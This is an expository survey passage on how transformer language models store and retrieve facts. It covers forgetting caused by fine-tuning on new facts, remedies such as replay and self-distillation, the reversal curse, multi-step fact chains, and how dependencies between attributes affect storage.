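New facts probably damage old ones in the MLPs, not in the attention patterns that look facts up. Zucchet and colleagues found these patterns very stable during fine-tuning, which mostly rules out disruption by new names. To test whether the damage could occur in the MLPs, they trained an MLP with 256 hidden units and no attention layers on 8,192 random keys, each paired with one of 30 values, and then added new pairs. This reproduced the main effects, including the partial benefit of replay, although similar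 curves in a toy model don't prove that the MLPs are where the damage occurs in a transformer.

A matrix memory with two keys is enough to show the overwriting. Let Princeton be (1, 0) and Lyon (0, 1), and give Mara Voss the key (1, 0). A memory that stores only her birth city is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Now add Mara Lind, born in Lyon, whose key is (0.8, 0.6). Before any training on her, the memory returns (0.8, 0), which means Princeton. This is a small-scale hallucination, caused by the overlap of 0.8 between the two keys. Training corrects the error, (0, 1) − (0.8, 0) = (−0.8, 1), by adding its outer product with her key:

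$$W'=W+\begin{pmatrix}-0.8\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.36&-0.48\\0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

The memory now gets Mara Lind right, but for Mara Voss it returns (0.36, 0.8), so it places her in Lyon too. Replay can repair this:

| After training on | Mara Voss: Princeton, Lyon | Mara Lind: Princeton, Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Mara Voss | 1, 0 | 0.8, 0 |
| Mara Lind | 0.36, 0.80 | 0, 1 |
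| Mara Voss again | 1, 0 | 0.51, 0.36 |
| Mara Lind again | 0.59, 0.51 | 0, 1 |

After the last step, the matrix gives the right city for both people. It could always store both facts, but training on Mara Lind alone didn't preserve the old one. If the two keys had been at right angles, learning the new fact would not have changed the old one.

### Facts that are hidden but not erased

A model may still store facts that it can no longer answer questions about. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. But when they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions, it could answer 96% of the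 other half, even after it had finished training on the new people. The model had kept the facts but lost the ability to answer questions with them. Freezing the lowest layers during the later training raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, without using any old data.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose facts overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered even though the model was not trained on group A again, and then slowly declined.

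Their explanation uses a small associative memory in which every key has a shared part $\mu$ and an individual part $e_i$:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The values of group A come from one half of the vocabulary, and those of group B and the new people from the other half. Early in fine-tuning, the errors on the new people all push toward the second half. Through the shared part of the keys, this push also moves the vector $h_a$ of every old person:

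$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new people. All the old vectors shift together, so the model's answers for group A come from the wrong half, but the differences between individuals remain.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed length. The larger the shared shift, the less of this length remains for the individual part. The shift therefore lowers the training loss as long as the new people's individual parts point to wrong answers. Once they point to the right ones, the shift raises the training loss, so training reverses it and group A's facts become readable again. Smaller changes to individual facts keep accumulating and cause the lasting forgetting.

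Subtracting the common shift removed the collapse in the transformer. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. They saw only slow forgetting when the new values came from the whole vocabulary. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiment, the new people's values presumably came from the same lists as the old people's, so a common shift doesn't readily explain the sharp drop there. It is unclear how much of that drop happened because old facts were erased.

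### New facts in pretrained models

Adding real facts to pretrained models has similar effects. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn unknown facts much more slowly than they learn to answer questions about facts they already know. As they do learn the unknown facts, they give more wrong answers about the ones they already knew.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced this with EntityQuestions, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other known facts first peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new ones. They also trained only some of the parameters:

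| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLPs only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | n/a | 95.8% |

Training the MLPs alone produced both the learning and the damage, as one would expect from the toy model.

Kaplan and colleagues also used invented facts to test whether overlap between names affects forgetting. When the new names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city, forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million new facts. This result agrees with the two-key example and is hard to explain as a lack of capacity.

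Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, added invented people to pretrained models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 people, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of them and tested it on the other half. In some runs, they replaced all the questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had never seen. When they did this for birth years, accuracy on birth years fell from 55% to 25%, but accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 points. A small number of unknown facts reduced accuracy much more when the training data contained no known facts about the same attribute.

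Adding new facts mainly hurt performance on questions with similar wording. In a test with reasoning questions, performance fell by 17–19% on questions worded much like those used for the new facts, whether or not they meant the same thing, and by 6–7% on differently worded questions.

Dang and colleagues also found that models trained on more unknown facts paid less attention to the name in a question and gave more wrong answers. When they added a penalty for changing the output of the attention layers, the model lost less accuracy on the affected attribute. Zucchet and colleagues observed stable attention, but they compared it with its level before fine-tuning, while Dang and colleagues compared it with a model fine-tuned on known facts. Fine-tuning on known facts itself increases attention to names, so part of the decline reflects the lack of that increase rather than a drop from the original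 level.

Forgetting also occurred in larger models. When one attribute consisted entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on that attribute fell by 81% of its original value in an 8-billion-parameter model, 74% in a 32-billion-parameter model and 54% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the larger models for less time and at a lower learning rate, so these figures don't show how forgetting changes with model size. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by less than 3% in the two larger models. With real facts from EntityQuestions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 37% on the affected attribute and 3% on the others.

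Earlier evidence on model size is also mixed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites one study in which forgetting increased with model size and another in which it depended on architecture and pretraining quality.

Large pretrained models can therefore forget roughly as sharply as small ones, but mostly on questions that resemble the new data. Forgetting may look so general in a model trained only on biographies because everything it has learned resembles the new data. Forgetting also depends on the mix of training data. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, the model already knew half of the facts, and these probably acted as a form of replay. Zucchet and colleagues saw their sharpest drops when the data included none of the people the model had already learned about.

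### Replay, penalties and late repairs

Wang and colleagues use their one-layer theory to predict which remedies should work. In that theory, the answers a token supports after long training depend on how often they occur with it in the current data, whatever the model learned before. A common remedy penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old data:

$$\text{loss on new text}\;+\;k\sum_j F_j\,\bigl(w_j-w_j^{\text{old}}\bigr)^2$$

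Here $w_j$ is a weight, $w_j^{\text{old}}$ its value before the new training, $F_j$ its estimated importance and $k$ the strength of the penalty. Such a penalty would normally also change the weights that training settles on. Wang and colleagues argue that it can't preserve the old facts about a token unless nearly every weight attached to that token counts as important, so in practice it only slows the forgetting. Replay instead puts the old answers back into the data, where they keep a weight of $1-\alpha$ if new text makes up a share $\alpha$.

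They tested this by adding 20,000 invented people to models that had learned 100,000. In Pythia-160M, first-token accuracy on the old people was 9.1% without a penalty and 8.7–9.1% with penalties of three strengths. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B show how much replay helps, even when it makes up only 10% of the data:

| Replay data | Old facts exactly right | New facts exactly right |
|---|---|---|
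| None | 5.1% | 65.2% |
| One biography of each old person | 78.1% | 84.2% |
| Two biographies of half the old people | 59.7% | 82.0% |
| Text generated by LAMOL | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| Text generated by STOC | 44.8% | 75.3% |

In the third row, the model recalled more than half of the old facts, even though only half of the people appeared in the replay data. It must therefore have recalled some facts about people who weren't in that data, which suggests that replay partly restores access to facts the model still stores.

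The methods in the last two rows are for developers who no longer have the old data. Both use the old model to write replay text. LAMOL, an earlier method, prompts it with special tokens. STOC, which Wang and colleagues propose, prompts it with the snippets of new text that receive the most attention. On real facts from the ZSRE dataset, Qwen2.5-0.5B retained old knowledge about equally well with either method (37.5%, compared with 34.6% without replay), but it learned more new facts with STOC.

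They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on legal texts and tested it on the other subjects in MMLU. It scored 22.5% without replay, 38.9% with LAMOL and 40.2% with STOC. Guessing on this four-choice test gives 25%, so the model without replay may have lost both the facts and the ability to handle the questions.

Kaplan and colleagues propose *self-distillation* as a remedy, which penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. They trained the model for one pass on known facts, kept a copy, and then penalised the model for giving different probabilities from the copy while it learned the new facts. This reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Accuracy on old facts was 91% with self-distillation and 78–84% with penalties on the weights, which fits Wang and colleagues' prediction. When the model was trained on ordinary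 instruction data, self-distillation also cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Dang and colleagues propose a repair called KnownPatch, which trains the model on the unknown facts first and on a small set of known facts last. When known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same data at random worked less well. KnownPatch also helped with attributes that the known facts didn't cover, so it does more than refresh the particular facts it includes. It also helped on real questions from EntityQuestions.

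### One cell with two values

A new fact can also contradict an old one about the same person. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, created biographies of 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They trained four pretrained models on all the biographies together, and trained comparison models without the contradictory versions. The models trained on both versions gave the university or employer from the second biography about half the time.

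Converting the vector at each layer of GPT-2 XL into word probabilities, as if it were the last layer, showed where the two values compete. With or without contradictions, the model became more certain from layer to layer until layer 40 of 48. After that, the model without contradictions continued to become more certain, while the model with contradictions became less certain. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

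Pham and colleagues then tried to switch the answer from the second value to the first. In one test, they replaced the output of a single late attention layer with that of the comparison model. In another, they amplified the 30 attention heads that contributed most to the first value. They repeated both tests with DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts that are disputed or change over time. The table shows how often the answer switched:

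| Model | One layer replaced, invented people | One layer replaced, DynamicQA | Heads amplified, invented people | Heads amplified, DynamicQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

The interventions were consistently less effective on real facts. With invented people, more of the selected heads supported only one of the two values. Pham and colleagues attribute this difference to pretraining, where both real answers may have appeared any number of times. The contradictions in DynamicQA were also partly artificial, because the researchers inserted alternative answers into its texts.

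They found no single set of heads that handled conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two values and the stronger signal determines the answer. Since they intervened only on attention, the results indicate where the model selects an answer but not where it stores the two values. Because both versions were in the same training mix, the experiment doesn't show whether a later correction replaces the old value or only competes with it.

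## Reversed, compared and chained queries

Every question so far has asked for one cell, given its row and column. A table can answer more than that. Suppose the small table also lists birth dates, and a second table gives each company's headquarters, with Halden Shipping in Rotterdam. A database can then answer four kinds of question from the same stored facts:

| Query | Example | What a database does |
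|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Where was Mara Voss born? | Reads one cell |
| Reverse search | Who was born in Princeton? | Goes down the birth-city column and returns the names in the matching rows |
| Comparison | Who is older, Mara Voss or Tobias Voss? | Reads two cells and compares them |
| Chain | Where is Mara Voss's employer based? | Reads one cell and uses its value as the row for the next lookup |

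A transformer can be nearly perfect at looking up facts and still fail completely at other kinds of question about them. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this in Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a follow-up to their biography experiments. They started with models that could look up nearly every fact after training on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each of 100,000 people. They fine-tuned these models on new kinds of question about up to half of the people and tested them on the other half.

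### Comparing stored values

Some questions were about whether a person's birth month is an even number, or which of two people has the later birth month. For other questions, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an invented rank. They fine-tuned some models on answers alone. Other models were also trained to write down the month or major before answering, which is a very short chain of thought. The columns give the number of people in the fine-tuning questions.

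| Question | Guessing | Answer only, 10,000 people | Answer only, 50,000 people | Value written first, 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Whose birth month is later? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Whose major ranks higher? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| By how many ranks do the majors differ? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

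Once the model has written "October", it only needs to classify a word in its own text, and almost all the remaining errors come from recalling the wrong month. In one run, the model wrote the right month for 91.0% of people and answered 94.2% of the even-month questions correctly. Classifying every correct month perfectly and guessing at random on the rest would give 95.5%. But training on answers that write out the value first barely helped when the model had to answer directly, where its accuracy on ranking majors was 55.0%.

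In slides for a talk, Allen-Zhu and Li report that models judging directly whether a month is even are right 50% of the time, the level of guessing. But their own table shows that the models do learn the rule. They need tens of thousands of examples to do so, even though there are only twelve cases. With 100 majors, the models were still close to chance after 2.5 million examples.

Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, also found that transformers can learn to compare values directly with a lot of practice. They trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on 20,000 bare facts about 1,000 entities and up to 12.6 practice questions per fact. The practice questions covered 90% of the entities, and the test used the rest. The model picked the entity with the largest or smallest of three values 91% of the time without writing any values down, and 96% of the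 time when it wrote them first. There were only about 20 possible values, far fewer than the 100 majors. The model put three entities in the correct order only 18% of the time without writing the values down, compared with 92% when it wrote them first.

A model that can recall a whole value can still fail to recall part of it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models gave full birth dates such as "October 2, 1996" almost perfectly, but when asked only for the year they were right about 20% of the time. They had learned to predict the year with the month and day already given. Similarly, when the biographies always gave the employer before the work city, the models correctly named the employer and then the city 98% of the time, but the city and then the employer only 5% of the time.

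### Searching from a value to a name

The reverse questions ranged from "who was born on this date?" to questions that listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Allen-Zhu and Li found accuracy close to zero on all of them, even though they had trained the models on the same questions about the other half of the people. Mixed training, larger models and repeating the full name in every sentence didn't help. Accuracy rose only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, so the questions no longer reversed the order of the text.

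Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found the same failure at about the same time and gave it its usual name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of invented celebrities, with 30 facts in each direction and 30 wordings of each fact. When given a description and asked for the name, the largest model was right 96.7% of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, and never if they had put the name first. In the name-first case, the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

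Adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders did not help models reverse facts they had seen in only one order. With lookups, by contrast, varied biographies of some people made facts about everyone else accessible. Models can easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the failure to left-to-right training. When a model trains on "Mara Voss was born in Princeton", reducing the error at "Princeton" teaches it to predict the city from her name. The model predicts her name before it reaches the city, so this sentence doesn't teach it to predict her name from the city.

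The earlier matrix memory for the three people's birth cities makes the asymmetry concrete. Multiplying $W$ by a person's key looks up the city, and multiplying the *transposed* matrix by a city's vector would do the reverse search:

$$W^\top u_{\text{Princeton}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

This equals Mara Voss's key. For Lyon the result is (0.6, 0.2), the sum of the keys of the two people born there. So in this toy memory the weights contain the information needed for a reverse search, but a transformer only multiplies by $W$.

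Changing the order of training improves performance on reversed queries, as expected if that order causes the failure. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute.

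### Knowing that "son" is the inverse of "father"

There is another possible reason for failing to reverse "Tobias Voss is the father of Emil Voss". The model may not have learned how "father" and "son" are related. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, separated the two explanations by training small GPT-2-style models on invented families. For most families the text stated each relation in both directions, but for 500 test families it stated only one. Two questions about Tobias and Emil then test different things:

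- "Who is the son of Tobias Voss?" needs the inverse word, but the answer still follows the order of the training text, from Tobias to Emil. Accuracy on such questions exceeded 95% in the best runs.
- "Who is the father of Emil Voss?" uses the same word as the training text but needs the opposite order. Accuracy was far lower.

Symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to learn, showed the same gap. The gap nearly disappeared for people's jobs, which the text gave in both orders. It also nearly disappeared in a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to produce words from left to right, although Zhu and colleagues consider their training of that model too immature for a full comparison. So order explains the reversal curse in these models, rather than a failure to understand the relation words.

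The models learned the relation words suddenly. Zhu and colleagues gave them prompts about unfamiliar people, such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", and checked whether they continued with A. Accuracy was near zero after training on 2,000 families and at least 95% after 10,000, provided each family's text came in ten versions. With one version, it was 13.5%. A GPT-2 already pretrained on real text stayed below 40% after 30,000 families and reached about 99% after 50,000. The researchers acknowledge that these prompts contain so few names that a model might succeed by simple matching. The questions about the test families are therefore better evidence that the models learned what the words mean.

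A model can learn the rule without remembering the facts it applies to. With 200,000 families, the models still handled strangers well, but accuracy on the test families fell below 5%. Deeper models did much better, which suggests that the shallower ones lacked capacity.

### The cost of a chain

To find where Mara Voss's employer is based, a model has to get from her name to Halden Shipping and from there to Rotterdam. Ravfogel and colleagues analyse such chains with their table of one-to-one maps, in which every value is also an entity with a row of its own. A question consists of an entity $s_0$ and relations $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and the answer is

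$$y=g_{r_k}\bigl(\cdots g_{r_1}(s_0)\bigr)$$

where $g_r$ is the map for relation $r$. A single lookup is the case $k=1$, which needs embeddings and an MLP whose size grows only with $R\log N$, for $N$ entities and $R$ relations.

For longer chains, they construct two transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps. Both have $k$ layers. One stores the whole table in its MLPs, so that each layer can do one lookup and pass the result on. The other stores the answers to all possible chains in its embeddings. Mara Voss's embedding would contain her employer, her employer's headquarters and everything else within $k$ steps of her. With $R$ relations there are $R^k$ chains of length $k$, so the embeddings grow exponentially with chain length.

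A model that writes out its steps avoids both problems. After it writes "Halden Shipping", that token becomes part of the input, and the model looks up its embedding, which contains the company's row. Each step is an ordinary lookup, so one layer is enough for a chain of any length.

Take two steps, 10 relations and a million entities, so that $\log_2 N$ is about 20. Ignoring constant factors, the theorems give these sizes:

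| Method | Layers | Embedding dimension | MLP width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, whole table in the MLPs | 2 | 25 | 10,000,000 |
| Direct, all two-step answers in the embeddings | 2 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Steps written out | 1 | 200 | 200 |

For four steps, the 2,000 becomes 200,000, while the 200 hardly changes.

These are designs that work, and a cheaper direct one might exist. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which they call near-optimal. Part of it says that a model answering directly needs at least

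$$\left\lfloor\frac{N}{2R^{2k}}\right\rfloor\Bigl[R^k(\log_2 N-1)-D\Bigr]-RD$$

bits in its attention and MLP weights, where $D$ is the number of bits in one embedding. In their single-lookup construction, an embedding that holds one row has about 1,200 numbers in this example. At one bit per number, the formula gives $50\times(1{,}893-1{,}200)-12{,}000$, or about 23,000 bits. That is tiny compared with an MLP ten million units wide. The theorem therefore shows that a model with row-sized embeddings can't answer these chains without storing something more in its weights, but it leaves a wide gap between what is necessary and what is known to be enough. The researchers acknowledge a gap for embeddings of intermediate size.

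They then trained one-layer transformers on a table of 2,048 entities. With written steps and learned embeddings, accuracy was near perfect even for four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, it fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. With frozen embeddings, the models failed at nearly everything, with or without written steps. However, the direct models had only one layer, while both direct constructions use one layer per step, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of too little depth from that of too little room in the embeddings.

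Even with 12 layers, Pengmei and colleagues' models scored 0% on two-step chains about entities outside the practice questions when they answered directly, and 100% when they wrote out the intermediate step. To answer directly, a model probably needs the second fact in a layer that comes after the first lookup. It had trained only on single facts about the held-out entities, so nothing in training required it to store those facts in a later layer as well. This explanation would also fit the benefit that looped models got from passing through the same layers several times. Even with written steps, accuracy was only 1% when the task was to find the one entity with given values for two attributes, which is a form of reverse search.

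### Reversed questions in language models

GPT-4 had the same weaknesses in 2023. Berglund and colleagues found that it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. In tests by Allen-Zhu and Li, when given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. It could find the preceding Bible verse by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. Verse numbers appear both before and after verses on the web, so each step followed an order the model had seen in training.

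The gap has since become much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model could complete a fact in its original context and then asked about it in both directions. When asked about facts it had stored, GPT-5 without written reasoning correctly answered 82.9% of the direct questions and 74% of the reversed ones. Reasoning raised both scores and narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

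It is hard to say how much of this progress is due to the models, because "direct" here means the order in one Wikipedia article. Other pages may well state the same fact in the reverse order, and including both orders in the training data is the remedy that works for invented people.

Calderon and colleagues also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. They conclude that models store the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model that stores it only in the forward direction can also answer a reversed multiple-choice question. If the options for "who was born in Princeton?" are Mara Voss and Tobias Voss, the model can look up each person's birth city and choose the person whose city matches.

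### Why written reasoning helps with a single fact

The theorems give a reason to write out the steps of a chain but no reason to write anything before a single lookup. Yet language models also benefit from reasoning before single lookups. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B on mostly one-step factual questions, with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made the models more accurate and produced right answers that hardly ever came up without it. In some cases, it nearly doubled the share of questions for which at least one of many attempts was right.

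Questions labelled as multi-step or as needing reasoning gained no more than simple ones. This is only weak evidence against the importance of chains, because about a tenth of the questions in that test were multi-step and the uncertainty was large. A proper test would compare one-step and two-step versions of the same questions.

Extra computation seems to be one of two sources of the benefit. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. On the first set, the gains shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler. Allen-Zhu and Li had seen no noticeable difference when they padded answers with meaningless words in their biography models, so the ability to benefit from filler may depend on scale or on training with long reasoning.

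Most of the benefit of reasoning comes from related facts that the model writes down. When the researchers extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off, they recovered most of the gain. The biography models trained on fixed-order text show a simple version of this effect, since they needed the preceding sentences to produce an employer. However, Gemini's final answers were more often wrong when its reasoning contained facts it had made up.

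By default, reasoning models don't make full use of step-by-step thinking to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction to think step by step improves their recall, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can also improve their recall.

### Training on invented chains

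Training on invented tables can also help models answer real questions. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on small worlds of 25 invented people, with questions such as who is the nephew of a certain person's friend. They rewarded only the final answer. On five benchmarks of multi-step questions, most of them drawn from Wikipedia, the scores of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose by between 56% and 131% relative to its original scores. Rewarding the answer format alone didn't help this model, so the gains didn't come only from better formatting. Its reasoning also contained more of the correct intermediate answers as training went on.

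In both training and testing, however, the prompt contained all the necessary facts. The models learned to connect facts in the prompt, but the study doesn't show that they got better at chaining facts stored in their weights. Training on arithmetic word problems and logic puzzles about liars also improved the scores, which suggests that the models partly learned a general habit of working in steps.

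Cheng and colleagues used their biographies with 39 relations to test chained questions, with the facts either given in the prompt or recalled from memory. After ordinary fine-tuning with written-out steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B did well on familiar kinds of chain in both cases. On chains that included a relation absent from all the practice questions, it got 69.5% right when the facts were in the prompt and 3.7% when it had to recall them. Practice in chaining facts from the prompt may therefore do little to help a model chain facts it has to recall.

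The main experiment used chained questions that combine stored facts with facts in the prompt. One might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new editor, where the prompt names the editor and the model has stored the other two facts. Fine-tuning directly on such questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar chains but only 18% on chains with a new relation. Reinforcement learning then added little, but it worked much better on a model that had first practised recalling stored facts and reading facts from the prompt as separate tasks. Training on 12,800 mixed questions nearly doubled this model's accuracy at every level of difficulty, and it then solved questions that the earlier version failed even in 512 attempts. Omitting practice in either skill removed most of the benefit.

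This model got some questions wrong both before and after reinforcement learning. Its first mistake on these questions was mostly in reading the prompt before reinforcement learning, but afterwards it was a failure to recall a stored fact in 70% of cases, usually near the end of the chain.

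## What a table of independent facts leaves out

In most of the invented tables so far, the cells are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to any other. Zucchet and colleagues chose this design to separate recall from reasoning. Mara Voss's university, major and employer give no clue that she was born in Princeton, so a model that reliably names the right city must have stored it. If the cells depended on each other, a right answer could also come from inference, and the score would reflect both abilities.

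Independence also makes a table of a given size as hard to store as possible. Ravfogel and colleagues call random facts the "incompressible worst case", because no rule can shorten the list. A network that can store any random table can also store a patterned table of the same size. They acknowledge that real knowledge differs from random facts in having, for example, correlated relations, attributes that accept only certain kinds of value, and words with more than one meaning. Some of these differences only make a table easier to store, but others change what a model learns or what counts as a right answer.

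### When one column predicts another

The exception to independence in bioS is the work city, which follows from the employer. If each of 100,000 people had a work city chosen independently from a list of 200, storing those cities would take about 764,000 bits. Storing one headquarters city for each of the 263 employers takes only about 2,000 bits.

A model that uses this shortcut links the city to the company and not to the person. The clearest evidence comes from a version of the data in which each person had five differently worded biographies, with the full name in every sentence and the work city always last. Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict the first token of each value from the model's internal vectors:

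| Where the probe reads the vector | Employer | Work city |
|---|---|---|
| Before any value has appeared | 98.1% | 58.8% |
| Right before the employer | 100% | 72.0% |
| Right before the work city | n/a | 99.9% |

The model retrieves nearly every employer from the name alone, but often not the work city, which the probe can read only once the employer is in the text. Shuffling the sentences also helps here, letting the probe predict the work city over 99% of the time before any value has appeared. Fine-tuned models also did worst on work city across the versions of bioS, even though New York is the right answer for 13.7% of the companies.

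The dependence therefore saves storage but turns a single lookup into a chain, which models handle badly unless they write out the intermediate step.

Most real columns predict each other only partly. For someone who already knows column $X$, the information left in column $Y$ is

$$H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)-I(X;Y)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the column and $I(X;Y)$, the mutual information, is the number of bits that $X$ reveals about $Y$. Suppose there are 200 cities, half of all people live where they were born, and the other half live in any of the remaining 199 cities with equal probability. Given the birth city, it takes 1 bit to record whether a person stayed and, for those who moved, another 7.64 bits to record where they went. That averages 4.82 bits per person instead of 7.64. For 100,000 people the saving is about 280,000 bits, or 140,000 parameters at 2 bits each.

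This pattern would also distort the usual measurement. A model that has stored everyone's birth city, but has no information about where the movers live, can reach a loss of 4.82 bits on home cities. The no-knowledge baseline is 7.64 bits, so the model would seem to have stored about 2.8 bits per person in the home-city column, even though it has learned only one general rule about that column.

### Cells that a model can infer

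Some regularities determine a missing cell completely. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, Rydel (2026) analysed when a model can fill in such a cell. The invented worlds resemble street grids in which the entities are corners, and three relations lead from a corner to its neighbor one block east, one block north and one block diagonally to the north-east. The model learns a position $x_a$ for every corner $a$ and a displacement $d$ for every relation. Training brings $x_a + d$ as close as possible to the position of the correct neighbor. The model has no built-in rule that a diagonal step equals a step east plus a step north.

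Suppose the training data contains three facts: corner $b$ is east of $a$, corner $c$ is north of $b$, and $c$ is diagonally across from $a$. A model that fits them all satisfies

$$x_a+d_E=x_b,\qquad x_b+d_N=x_c,\qquad x_a+d_{NE}=x_c$$

Combining these equations cancels the positions and leaves $d_E+d_N=d_{NE}$. The rule then holds on the whole grid, including for diagonals that never appeared in training. But if the only diagonal facts are about corners that no observed route connects, the positions don't cancel. The model can then fit every training fact with a wrong diagonal displacement, and more training on the same facts won't necessarily correct it.

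Rydel took networks in this situation and added one diagonal fact joining the two ends of an observed route. After another 2,000 passes through the data, the shallowest networks got 77% of the withheld diagonals right, and the two deeper designs got all of them. Without the added fact, accuracy was 3% to 11%.

In another experiment, the networks had learned two separate grids, and Rydel added one fact that connected them. On average, the networks went from correctly answering at most 1 of 80 withheld questions about how the grids relate to correctly answering between 78 and 80. In 468 of 600 runs, the network then got at least one old fact wrong, probably because one grid had to move as a whole, but all except one of these runs recovered.

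In a table of independent facts, each new fact lets a model answer one more question correctly. On these grids, one new fact can let it answer dozens more, so the number of questions a model can answer is a poor measure of how many facts it has stored.

Rydel's networks are linear, have no attention and combine relations by adding displacements, so the results may not carry over to transformers. But small transformers can also infer unstated facts. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) placed 2,048 entities in three random rings and trained a two-layer transformer on random walks between them. Each step of a walk follows a relation to a neighbor one to four places away in one of the rings, clockwise or anticlockwise. For some pairs of opposite relations, one direction never appeared on its own in training, only as part of a longer route. The model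 still gave the right neighbor for that direction 94% to 99% of the time. Models trained on biographies fail on reversed facts, but the walks gave this model practice in both directions.

### Relations that share a property

Different columns can also hold nearly the same information. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, using Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps from entity to answer. They fitted a map for each relation in GPT-J, then applied each map to the entities of every other relation.

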